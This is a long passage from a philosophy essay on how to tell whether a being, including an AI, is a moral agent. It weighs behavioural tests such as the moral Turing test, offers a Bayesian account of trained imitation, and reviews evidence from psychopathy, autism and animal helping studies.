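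*Enabling* conditions help to bring something about or keep it going without being part of what it is. For example, a woman must eat and breathe to live long enough to become a grandmother, but neither is part of what being a grandmother is. Human moral agents need food, sleep and a working brain, and probably also need to have grown up around other people. Losing an enabling condition can end someone's moral agency just as losing a constitutive one would, so we can't tell which kind a condition is from the fact that people need it.

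This matters for several disputes about feeling. Every moral agent we know of is conscious. Véliz can explain this by saying that feeling is part of moral agency, and Semler by saying that feeling is how human beings happen to acquire moral agency. Rodogno's claim that people need emotions to learn what wrongness is could be true on either explanation. If feeling only enables moral agency, another kind of being might become a moral agent in some other way.

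The difference between constitutive and evidential criteria matters most when we meet something unfamiliar. Suppose the grandmother has an identical twin. The DNA test will match the twin to the grandchild just as well, although she is only a great-aunt. The test is a sufficient sign only when there are no twins, whereas a woman whose daughter has a son is always a grandmother. Similarly, behaviour that is excellent evidence of moral agency among humans may be much weaker evidence in TJ's case, because TJ could behave that way without being a moral agent, just as the twin can match the grandchild without being the grandmother.

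### Keeping the behaviour fixed

To find out how someone is using a criterion, we can imagine telling them something new about TJ's internal workings or origin while holding fixed all of TJ's behaviour, including what TJ *would* do in other circumstances. They might conclude that TJ is not a moral agent, become less confident that TJ is one, or keep the same view.

If we discovered that TJ's brain is made of gummy worms, most people would probably become less confident, because it is hard to see how sweets could understand anything. But suppose scientists then found that the worms pass signals to one another in a network as intricate as a human brain. If our confidence came back, we must have treated the gummy worms as a sign that TJ lacked something else, not as disqualifying in themselves.

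The case is different if tiny people in a control room discuss every decision and then pull TJ's levers. There is certainly moral agency inside TJ, but it seems to belong to them. Many people would stop counting TJ as a moral agent, or would at least transfer that status to the tiny people.

If a magician still chooses each of TJ's thoughts, that matters a great deal to whether TJ is a moral agent. It doesn't seem to matter much if the magician made TJ last year and then left TJ alone, unless moral agency requires a history. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the process that produces an action must be the agent's own, so facts about where that process came from can be part of what makes something a moral agent, not just evidence that it is one.

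Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, uses two well-known cases of this kind from the philosophy of mind. In one, a human can face only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime and give only finitely many distinguishable responses, so in principle someone could store them all on a chip and build a creature that the chip controls. This "Blockhead twin" would behave like the human in every situation, but only by looking up entries on a list. If a boulder were about to crush one of them and you could choose which to save, Köhler thinks you should clearly save the human, and that the best explanation is that the twin has no mind.

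In his other case, the Global Brain, everyone on Earth gets a phone and acts as a single neuron, calling certain numbers when they get calls from certain others. The network controls a robot that behaves much as we do. Many people feel that the whole system has no mind, and would shut it down to save a human life. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how internal states interact with each other and with the world, reply that the system is too big for us to see as one thing, and that a microbe travelling through a human brain might make the same mistake. Köhler points out that anyone convinced by this reply will also start to think that the Global Brain matters morally. People's judgments about moral status seem to follow their judgments about minds.

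Köhler's cases are about which beings can be wronged, but the Blockhead twin is at least as instructive about moral agency. If a patient refused an injection, a nurse's Blockhead twin would put the syringe down, and if he agreed, it would go ahead. Its behaviour changes with the moral reasons exactly as the nurse's does. But the refusal only selects an entry on its list of responses, and nothing in the twin treats it as a reason to stop. Any sensitivity to refusals was used in writing the list. So behaving exactly as a moral agent would, in every actual and possible situation, doesn't seem to be enough for acting for moral reasons.

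Behaviour is still very good evidence, because nobody could build a Blockhead twin: its list of answers would be unimaginably long. If TJ handles years of unexpected situations well, the panel can be confident that TJ isn't looking up the answers, even though that is possible in principle.

### Judging others by what they do

*Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends ethical behaviourism as a view about moral patients. Danaher thinks that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being whose moral status nearly everyone accepts, we should give the robot the same status. He rejects the idea that no amount of acting like a person could ever be enough. One critic's joke suggested this idea after Sophia, a robot with humanlike facial expressions, received Saudi Arabian citizenship in 2017.

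He treats behaviour as evidence of moral status and doesn't claim that moral status consists in it. He is willing to accept that animals matter because they are sentient. But he argues that nobody can observe sentience directly, so everyone has to infer it from behaviour, and that the right kind of behaviour is sufficient grounds for the inference. In the table's terms, his criterion is evidential and sufficient.

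Suppose your doctor tells you that your spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, is an alien from Andromeda with a silicon-based body. Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that your spouse no longer matters. He also denies that being designed makes a difference, since we wouldn't think less of a baby whose parents had chosen its genes.

This still allows for deception. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him jumping up and down in the street, you can conclude that he was faking. But Danaher points out that the evidence against him is also behaviour. When a reviewer asked what we should do about a *confirmed* zombie, Danaher answered that there couldn't be one, because no evidence could outweigh the evidence of its behaviour.

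If a system's internal workings changed but its behaviour stayed the same, Danaher would judge it as he had before, and so would someone who thought that moral agency consists only in behaviour. The two views differ on whether that judgement could be mistaken. Danaher has to admit that a zombie, which behaves like us but has no conscious experience, might fool him, even if he could never find out.

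Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that we are really inferring an underlying property because it best explains the behaviour, so other evidence can count too. A robot might look for food like a hamster, roar like a lion when someone hits it and wag its tail like a dog. It doesn't behave like any particular animal, so we would learn nothing by simply comparing it with one. But if a robot dog's yelps were good evidence that it felt pain, this robot's roars would be too, because the test is whether pain explains the behaviour.

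The robot dog seems much less like a real one once we ask what explains its behaviour. It may yelp because it is in pain, or because engineers designed it to yelp when kicked. Smids thinks the second explanation is far more plausible, since we know of no way to build a robot that feels pain, and adding pain wouldn't make the toy work better. The robot's materials are also evidence. Real dogs share our evolutionary history and have nervous systems like ours, which makes it more likely that their yelps have the same cause as our own. Smids doesn't claim that only biological creatures can feel pain. He accepts behaviour as enough evidence for other humans, because we already know how humans work.

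In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher replies by separating three questions: what moral status consists in, what counts as evidence of it, and how to get from that evidence to a conclusion. He says ethical behaviourism is mainly about the evidence and is compatible with inference to the best explanation. He concedes that we need some idea of what moral status consists in, or we wouldn't know why yelping matters more than sweating. He still thinks evidence about design and materials is less reliable than behavioural evidence and can't defeat it.

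That last claim is the hardest to accept. We know how people make toy dogs about as reliably as we know anything. It would be odd to ignore that knowledge because the dog yelps convincingly, when engineers designed it to do so.

### Looking at the mechanisms

Henry Shevlin takes a position between these two. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021), he proposes that we treat an artificial system as a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with humans or animals we already count as patients. Danaher reports that these mechanisms might include memory for particular events, awareness of one's own thinking, and an internal way of registering things as desirable or undesirable.

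This is supposed to help when someone games the test. If we announced that approaching some things and avoiding others was evidence of real preferences, an engineer could build a machine that did only that. It should also help with Shevlin's hypothetical deep-sea slug, which reacts to injury much as more complex animals do, but through simple mechanisms in its skin and without a central nervous system. Most people would hesitate to say that the slug was suffering.

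Danaher questions this hesitation. He points out that some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most of us have, yet behave fairly normally, and nobody should doubt that they matter morally. He adds that people can game physiological tests too, for instance by clenching their muscles during a lie detector test. His main objection is that cognitive evidence itself depends on behaviour. Scientists learned what brain regions do by seeing what people could no longer do after damage to them, which scans alone could not have shown.

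This is true of how scientists learned to read the scans, but the scans can still add evidence now. Doctors learned what shadows on an X-ray mean partly by operating on people, and today an X-ray can reveal a broken bone in someone who has no complaints. Similarly, once we know which mechanisms go with pain in animals whose pain we don't doubt, finding that the slug lacks them all is new evidence that it doesn't feel pain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the slug might feel pain in some other way.

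Most of this carries over to moral agents, but the list of mechanisms would have to be different. The mechanism that registers things as desirable or undesirable may be central to whether a being can suffer, whereas for moral agency we would want to know how the being picks out moral reasons and whether they affect its decisions.

The cause of the behaviour also matters more directly, because acting for a moral reason means that the reason explains, in the right way, what you do. If TJ returns a lost wallet only because returning wallets impresses the panel, TJ isn't acting for a moral reason. With a dog's yelp, by contrast, we ask about the cause to find out whether the dog is in pain, and the pain is separate from the yelp.

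A being that was trained to behave well may still be able to act for moral reasons. Parents train their children to say sorry, and eventually the children mean it. A being can be trained and also respond to moral reasons, whereas the two explanations of the toy dog's yelp seem unable to both be true. We have to ask what the training taught it to respond to, which might be other people's needs or only the approval of whoever was watching.

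### The Moral Turing Test

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discuss a test of moral agency modelled on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. Judges question a human and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. They also consider giving the judges descriptions of what each has done, since someone can act well without being good at talking about morality.

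The judges could identify the machine because it behaves *better* than the human. Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judges say which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. But this would be easy if the human were only moderately moral, and we might expect more of a machine that makes decisions in a hospital than of the average person.

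Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing any such test on imitation. They argue that a machine can imitate good moral reasoning by deceiving the judges, that its actual reasoning may be inadequate, and that it may behave worse than a machine not required to seem human. They would prefer engineers to design systems that base their decisions explicitly on norms, so that others can inspect and verify how they decide.

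This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't settle whether a system is a moral agent. A lift controller could represent its safety rules openly, and inspectors could verify that it always follows them, without anyone thinking it was a moral agent. The panel also can't redesign TJ. But the idea that we should look at how a decision was made, as well as what was decided, still applies. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, still defends the test as a good sufficient test of whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. Failing it would then prove nothing, since a good moral agent might speak strangely.

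In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea on 286 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of short passages about why some action was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A university student wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, an AI language model that newer systems have since far surpassed, wrote the other. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

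At first the participants didn't know a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and thought their author was more virtuous and a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test.

Then the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of the participants got more than half of the pairs right, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Participants most often cited word choice and length as clues, though Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of the computer's passages may also have been one.

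Participants could read only one short answer to each question and couldn't ask a follow-up, and GPT-4 wasn't trying to pass for human. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the high ratings to style. In a later experiment, *A moral Turing test*, people often struggled to tell AI justifications from human ones. They also agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had actually written them, so judges in such tests may partly be reporting what they already think about machines.

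These results concern moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs. Moral *competence* also requires producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the best answer in the class performs as well as the student who wrote it. A few paragraphs about robbery and funerals can't show whether language models also have moral competence.

### How much a pass is worth

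Some invented numbers show how much a test result can depend on what we know about the candidate. Suppose that before the test, the panel thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that TJ is capable of acting for moral reasons. A capable being passes the test with probability 0.95, and an incapable one with probability 0.05. If TJ passes, the probability that TJ is capable becomes

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

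Now suppose the panel learns that somebody trained TJ to imitate people who pass such tests, so that TJ would pass with probability 0.8 even if incapable. Suppose also that a hundred out of every thousand candidates like TJ are capable.

| | Capable candidates who pass | Incapable candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate who passes is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training to imitate | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 95 in 140, about 0.68 |
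| Trained to imitate | 95 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 95 in 815, about 0.12 |

In the second case, passing barely changes the panel's initial view. TJ gave the same answers in both cases, and the news about the training made those answers weaker evidence without making TJ any less capable. This is a numerical version of Smids's point about the robot dog.

The panel could give more tests, but even if the results were independent, passing about seventeen of the weakened tests would be only as convincing as passing one of the good ones. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because training that helps with one test is likely to help with the next. The panel would do better to find a task that the training didn't prepare TJ for. A failure would still be informative, because only 5 of the capable candidates fail, compared with 180 of the incapable imitators. It would lower the probability that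 TJ is capable to about 0.03.

The calculation also shows why it matters whether behaviour is constitutive of being capable or only evidence of it. If being capable consisted only in passing the test, no incapable candidate could pass, and a pass would be conclusive however TJ had learned to do it. Anyone who thinks the news about the training should make the panel less sure is therefore treating behaviour as evidence.

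### Whether blame makes people responsible or marks them as responsible

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes that Strawson connected with responsibility make someone responsible or are only evidence that they are. On the first view, the attitudes are like people's acceptance of a banknote as payment, which makes it money. On the second, they are like a jeweller's opinion that a ring is gold, which is evidence but doesn't make it gold.

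On one reading of Strawson, being responsible is like being money, in that it depends on how people treat it in practice. Gary Watson wrote in 1987 that, for Strawson, we can only understand what being responsible is by looking at the practice of holding people to account, and that this practice doesn't rest on an independent fact that they are responsible. On the other reading, which Brink and Nelkin favour, attitudes such as resentment are a guide to who is responsible, and they are appropriate when the person has the capacities that responsibility requires.

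We can also apply the fixed-behaviour test here, this time keeping everybody's *reactions* fixed. Suppose a village has resented a man for thirty years because he insulted people at a wedding. A doctor then discovers that he had a brain tumour that left him unable to understand what he was saying. The villagers would think they had been wrong about him for thirty years, not that he was responsible until they stopped resenting him. This strongly suggests that resentment is evidence of responsibility and doesn't create it.

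Defenders of the first reading can reply that the practice has its own standards, such as withdrawing your resentment when you learn about something like the tumour. On this view, a responsible person is someone it would be *appropriate* to resent, whether or not anybody does. This is a much better view, and it is close to Wallace's. But Wallace thinks resentment is appropriate because the person can grasp moral reasons and act on them, so the panel would have to look for the same things in TJ on either view.

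The two readings give different answers if a practice changes. Shevlin, in *Consciousness, machines, and moral status*, predicts that if questions about the moral status of machines are ever settled, it will probably be because closer relationships with AI shift public attitudes. He may be right about what will happen. But if everyone came to resent their satnavs, this would make satnavs responsible only if resentment creates responsibility without having to meet any standard, which hardly anyone believes.

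### Criteria that nobody could test

Semler requires criteria to be testable in principle. This rules out, for example, the view that consciousness is necessary for moral agency but that nothing could count as evidence that a being is conscious.

The natural objection is that this confuses what is true with what we can know. Moral agency could depend on something that leaves no evidence. The last dinosaur either ate on its last morning or didn't, even though nobody will ever find out which.

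One reply is that moral agency, unlike what a dinosaur ate for breakfast, is a concept people need to use. We have to decide whom to blame and whom to trust, and we can only go by what we can find out. Danaher makes a similar argument about moral status, based on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But this only shows that our duties depend on our evidence. A jury that weighs the evidence carefully may be right to convict a man who is in fact innocent.

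So Semler's demand is better read as a rule about which criteria can help us reach a decision, not about which are true. Semler also suggests that observable functions could still give useful evidence to someone who thinks moral agency involves more than functions.

The demand also has more force against some opponents than others. Anyone who says that a moral agent needs a feature that nobody can detect has to explain how we know that our neighbours have it. The usual answer is that each of us knows our own case, and that our neighbours have similar bodies and behave in similar ways. But that comparison is itself a kind of test. It works reasonably well for neighbours but much less well for TJ, whose body is nothing like ours. So a criterion could be testable in people but not in TJ, just as the DNA test is reliable except when somebody has an identical twin. That would frustrate the panel,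 but it wouldn't be a reason to think the criterion was false.

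## Is concern for others necessary? The evidence from psychopathy and autism

If concern for others is necessary for moral agency, a person who had none could not be a moral agent. Philosophers have looked for such people in two groups, people with psychopathy and autistic people. Clinicians describe people with psychopathy as callous, manipulative and free of guilt. Older research describes autistic people as lacking empathy too, though many researchers now dispute this, and many autistic people are plainly conscientious. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith ask in *Autism, Morality and Empathy* why autistic people have a sense of morality and people with psychopathy don't, if both groups have a deficit in empathy.

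The question assumes that both groups lack the same thing, but psychologists use "empathy" for at least three things, which Petrova (2026) distinguishes in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*. Suppose a colleague has just learned that her father is ill:

- *Cognitive empathy* is working out that she is upset, and why.
- *Affective empathy* is feeling some of her sadness yourself.
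- *Empathic concern* is sympathising with her and wanting to help.

Someone may find another person's crying so upsetting that he leaves the room, which shows affective empathy but not much concern. Concern is closer to regard for others than either affective empathy or cognitive empathy is.

On the usual account, autistic people have trouble mainly with cognitive empathy, and people with psychopathy mainly with the other two kinds. If people with psychopathy turned out to be impaired as moral agents and autistic people did not, that would suggest that caring about others matters more to moral agency than understanding what they think and feel.

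### Hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas

The best-known evidence that people with psychopathy have an impaired grasp of morality comes from a test for children. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed it in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. An experimenter tells a child about one pupil who hits another and about a pupil who wears pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asks whether each act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at a different school, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher didn't mind.

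In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to twenty offenders charged with murder or manslaughter, ten of whom had psychopathy. The ten without psychopathy drew the usual distinction, while the ten with it treated both kinds of rule alike and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why something was wrong. Blair thought this was due to a lack of empathy, since someone who isn't bothered by other people's distress may not notice that hitting differs from wearing pyjamas.

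But the offenders with psychopathy said that wearing pyjamas would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. This is the opposite of the mistake you might expect, which is to say that hitting would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed to get out early. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the answers could equally mean that these offenders saw all rules as moral ones.

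In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 offenders in prison a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The offenders had to pick which half, which was meant to stop them from making a good impression by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but intelligence did, as did some narrower traits, including the emotional side of psychopathy.

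Levy objects that telling people half the acts belong in each group makes the task easier, and that the researchers asked what most people would think, not what the offenders thought themselves. An anthropologist could do well on such a test in a village whose morality she rejects. The second objection is good, but it leaves us without evidence about what the offenders believed rather than showing that they lacked moral beliefs.

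*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a later study in which researchers gave American online workers moral dilemmas and asked some of them what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. If people with strong psychopathic traits only misunderstood society's standards, their answers should have differed from other people's by the same amount whichever question they were asked. The results suggested that they differed partly in what they thought society accepts and partly in their own standards.

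The test itself also has a problem. Shoemaker cites an experiment by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who used moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious. With these examples, ordinary children no longer treated the two kinds differently. If ordinary children can fail the test because of the examples chosen, an adult who fails it may still understand morality.

### What the larger reviews found

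*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of moral judgement with 4,376 participants. It didn't include Turiel's test. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's judgements. The average correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be smaller than 0.14, although this difference could be due to chance.

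Even the small correlation is hard to interpret. It was 0.16 for dilemmas like the one about the man on the footbridge, where the researchers counted pushing him as the unusual answer. But many utilitarians would push him, and they are still considered moral agents. For tests of moral reasoning, the correlation was 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant.

A second analysis, based on questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant, bears more directly on concern for others. People with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), but not clearly less to loyalty. Marshall and colleagues treat these as differences in moral taste rather than deficits. That seems too generous for harm, since giving little weight to other people's suffering is much of what people mean by callousness. Still, the correlation is far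 too weak to suggest that people with high scores give harm no weight.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) offers one reason the effects are so small. Standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about frightening people and physically harming them, psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing emotional distress.

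Other researchers doubt that people with psychopathy lack empathy. In 2025 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people clinicians had assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard tool in prisons and courts. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the studies reported 1,672 results about empathy, and only 11% were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that people with psychopathy differ in empathy.

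Studies with more statistical power found differences in 11% of results, against 19% for the weaker studies. We would expect the reverse if the count were low because small studies often miss real differences. A better objection to the count is that many of the tests asked people to recognise emotions in faces or videos, which someone can do well without caring about other people.

Studies that use questionnaires with the general public have found something different. In research that Petrova reported in June 2026, Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards surveyed three hundred adults with an average age of about twenty. The three kinds of empathy together accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness, but only 8% of the variation in antisocial behaviour. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because questionnaires about callousness and concern ask rather similar things, so people's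 answers were bound to agree to some extent.

Researchers also disagree about whether people with psychopathy react less to emotional situations. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the findings conflict because some studies use clinicians' assessments and others use self-reports.

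The evidence up to 2026 therefore gives little support to the idea that people with psychopathy can't tell right from wrong. It is more plausible that some of them care less about other people, but researchers haven't shown that they lack all concern for them.

### Autism and respect for reasons

Autism affects how people communicate and take part in social life, and autistic people differ a great deal from one another. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses autism to argue against the view that moral agency depends on empathy. She writes about autistic people whom she calls "high-functioning", a label that Hens et al. (2019) avoid, partly because it doesn't always convey how well someone functions or how hard their daily life is.

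Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out Kennett's argument roughly like this:

1. People with psychopathy are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but they aren't amoral.
3. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral.
4. The difference is that autistic people have a "reverence for reason". They want to act on reasons that would hold for anyone, and people with psychopathy don't.

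Kennett concludes that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency and that Kant was closer to the truth than Hume. Korsgaard holds that an agent steps back from an impulse to ask whether it is a good reason to act. Kennett's view is similar, but she adds that the agent must care about the answer.

Bollard rejects the second premise. In one study, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice. But when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the others. Similarly, Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist, once didn't notice that the neurologist Oliver Sacks was tired and thirsty after a long journey, but she was deeply affected when he told her about a young man who had terribly injured himself. Following the autistic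 writer Jim Sinclair, Bollard describes the difficulty as one of understanding, not of caring.

More recent research mostly supports Bollard. *Empathy and Autism* (Brett, Preece and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea that autistic people have little or no empathy a common mischaracterisation. However, *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, a 2024 study of 34 autistic people and 33 others, found that the autistic group scored lower on average for both emotional and cognitive empathy. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) reports that studies consistently find differences in cognitive empathy but disagree about emotional empathy. According to *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*, some of the differences may reflect alexithymia,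 a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that some autistic people also have, rather than autism itself.

Autistic people may not be the only ones who have difficulty understanding others. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), written by an autistic author, responds to the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum and others who argue that autistic people aren't full moral agents. Some studies have found that autistic people get on better with each other than non-autistic people do with them. If so, each group has trouble understanding the other, and anyone who thinks this limits autistic people's moral agency should think it limits non-autistic people's too.

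Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett in 2008. She agrees that many autistic people care strongly about principles, but denies that reason alone explains this, because something has to make people care about acting on good reasons. McGeer thinks human morality grows out of three kinds of emotional concern: compassion for other people, concern about one's place in society, and concern for order and meaning in the world. In her view, autistic people's respect for moral principles may come largely from the third.

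If McGeer is right, Kennett's autistic agents don't support Kant, because feeling still drives what they do. But they don't support the requirement of concern for others either, since a love of order isn't directed at people. Suppose Nadia, who fits McGeer's description, discovers that her firm has been overcharging an elderly customer, and reports it because it bothers her when a rule applies to some customers but not others. If she would be just as bothered had the firm undercharged him, she is like the man who avoids stepping on people's feet only because it is against his rule. If she minds the overcharging more because the customer loses money he was entitled to keep, she does have regard for him.

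There is some reason to expect the second answer. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* (2023) says that autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others, even though they depend less on other people's approval. Depending less on approval can be an advantage. If everybody in Nadia's office thinks the overcharging is fine, a colleague who relies on their approval may come to agree, while Nadia goes on applying the rule. Wanting to justify yourself to people is a way of recognising that they have claims on you, which is the part of regard Darwall emphasises. You can recognise those claims without quick mind-reading or shared feelings.

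The evidence from autism counts against requiring a moral agent to be good at working out what others think and feel. It doesn't show that a moral agent could lack regard for others, because autistic people typically have it.

### Whether people with psychopathy are accountable

Suppose a man with psychopathy befriends a widow and cheats her out of her savings. Gary Watson thinks we can rightly call this cruel, because the man chose and planned it, and it shows what he values. But Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarises Watson's view as blaming the man for cruelty without holding him morally accountable. Holding him accountable means making a moral demand of him, and Watson thinks this makes no sense if he can't recognise that other people's interests give them claims on him.

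Critics object to this position for opposite reasons. Some think cruelty is enough to justify blame. The widow is angry because the man knew what he was doing to her and did it anyway, and it would be strange to tell her that she can call him cruel but mustn't resent him. Dana Nelkin argues instead that someone with no moral competence can't be cruel either. We don't think a cat is cruel when it plays with a mouse. But the man, unlike the cat, knows exactly what he is doing to his victim, so the comparison doesn't settle whether he is cruel. On Nailer's basic standard, he would presumably count as a moral agent if he wanted her to suffer, because ill will is a desire about another person's mental states.

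In 2007 Levy used Blair's results to argue that people with psychopathy should have little or no moral responsibility for the harm they do. He thought that if they see robbing someone as no worse than double-parking, they don't understand what is wrong with robbery. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols replied that we blame people for breaking conventional rules too. Levy answered that such rules usually have moral reasons behind them. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because it upsets the plans of people relying on the queue. He is right about queues, but his argument still depends on Blair's finding, which the 2012 study didn't reproduce.

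Levy argues in a 2013 paper that even if people with psychopathy know which acts are wrong, their acts have less moral content than other people's because they don't appreciate the moral reasons involved. He imagines a man with psychopathy in a slave-owning community who breaks its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. In Levy's view, the man's failure to help has little moral content because he isn't responding to the slave's right to be free. Levy thinks breaking a *good* rule would look the same to this man, so we should excuse him for that too.

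But he can tell the two situations apart. In the second, he knows he is hurting somebody, and Levy allows that he may deliberately ignore this. He may not see her distress as a *moral* reason to stop, but Huck didn't think of Jim's freedom as a moral reason either. If people like Huck can deserve credit for responding to such facts, it isn't obvious why anyone should be excused for ignoring them.

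Levy's other argument concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive your past and imagine your future. People need it to pursue long-term plans. Levy thinks that someone who lacks it can't fully understand that other people have such plans too, and so can intend to cause pain but not to ruin somebody's life. He cites an offender who hoped to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, and another who robbed elderly women and said they had got their money's worth.

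These remarks are chilling, but the second could just be an excuse. A swindler who persuades a widow that his scheme will pay for her grandson's education has to understand that she has plans. Levy also accepts that some people with psychopathy plan well, and that we should reduce blame only to the extent that a person has these deficits. This makes his conclusion more plausible, but it then applies only to certain individuals with psychopathy.

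### What the two groups can show

What any of this shows about moral agency depends on whether concern for others is part of it or only a sign of it.

| What we find | If concern is constitutive | If concern is only evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has no capacity for concern | They aren't a moral agent | They are less likely to be one, but other evidence could outweigh this |
| Someone has no capacity for concern but clearly acts for moral reasons and answers for their conduct | The criterion is false | The sign was misleading in this case |
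| Someone feels less concern than most people | They may still be a moral agent, because they have the capacity | They are at most slightly less likely to be one |
| Someone has no concern but judges correctly what is wrong | They still aren't a moral agent | Their judgement counts in their favour |

The second row describes the only finding that could refute the constitutive view, and neither group clearly provides an example. Autistic people act for moral reasons, but they generally have concern for others. People with psychopathy may have less concern, but the studies mostly measure what they judge to be wrong, not whether they ever refrain from doing something *because* it is wrong. To test the constitutive view, researchers would have to find someone who has no concern for anybody but still keeps a promise when doing so requires a real sacrifice, and show that the person keeps it because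 they promised.

The evidential view has its own difficulty, because people often judge concern by its usual expressions, such as eye contact or a quick word of comfort, and these are better evidence in some people than in others. An autistic man who hears that his colleague's father is ill might say nothing, look at the floor and do her share of the work that week. Anyone looking only for a sympathetic face would wrongly conclude that he didn't care.

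Group averages can't settle whether a particular person is a moral agent either. Suppose we divide people into equal halves by psychopathy score, and again by how unusual their moral judgements are. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 54 of every 100 people in the high-psychopathy half would be in the half with more unusual judgements, compared with 46 of every 100 in the low-psychopathy half. Using someone's psychopathy score to guess which half their judgements fall in would be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

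A diagnosis of psychopathy doesn't by itself show that someone lacks concern for others. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes psychopathy as a continuum with a conventional threshold. On the Psychopathy Checklist, a clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of twenty items, and the usual threshold is 25 or 30 points out of 40. Only one item is specifically about callousness and lack of empathy, so a man could score 30 without any points for that item if he were impulsive, dishonest and often in trouble with the law, among other things. To find out whether he has regard for others, we would have to look at how he treats them, including whether he has ever stopped doing something because someone complained.

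## Are attunement and concern enough without reflection? The case of animals

Animals raise the question of whether caring about others is enough for moral agency, whereas the doubt about people with psychopathy was whether they care about anyone. A dog that hears a child crying may go over and lick the child's hands. It seems to notice that something is wrong and to want to help, but it presumably never asks itself whether it ought to. If the dog isn't a moral agent, then attunement and concern aren't enough for moral agency, and we should be able to say what else the dog would need.

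It isn't obvious that any animal acts out of concern. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) describes a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that gave another monkey painful electric shocks. Most went without the food; one refused to eat for five days and another for twelve. They seem to have made a sacrifice for the other monkey's sake, but they might instead have found its reactions unbearable and wanted them to stop.

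### Rats that free other rats

The best-known recent evidence comes from rats. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut a rat in a small restrainer in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate loose outside. The free rat had not been trained to open the restrainer, but it could release the trapped rat by pushing hard enough to tip the door over. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door by a set time, an experimenter opened it halfway, and that session didn't count as a success.

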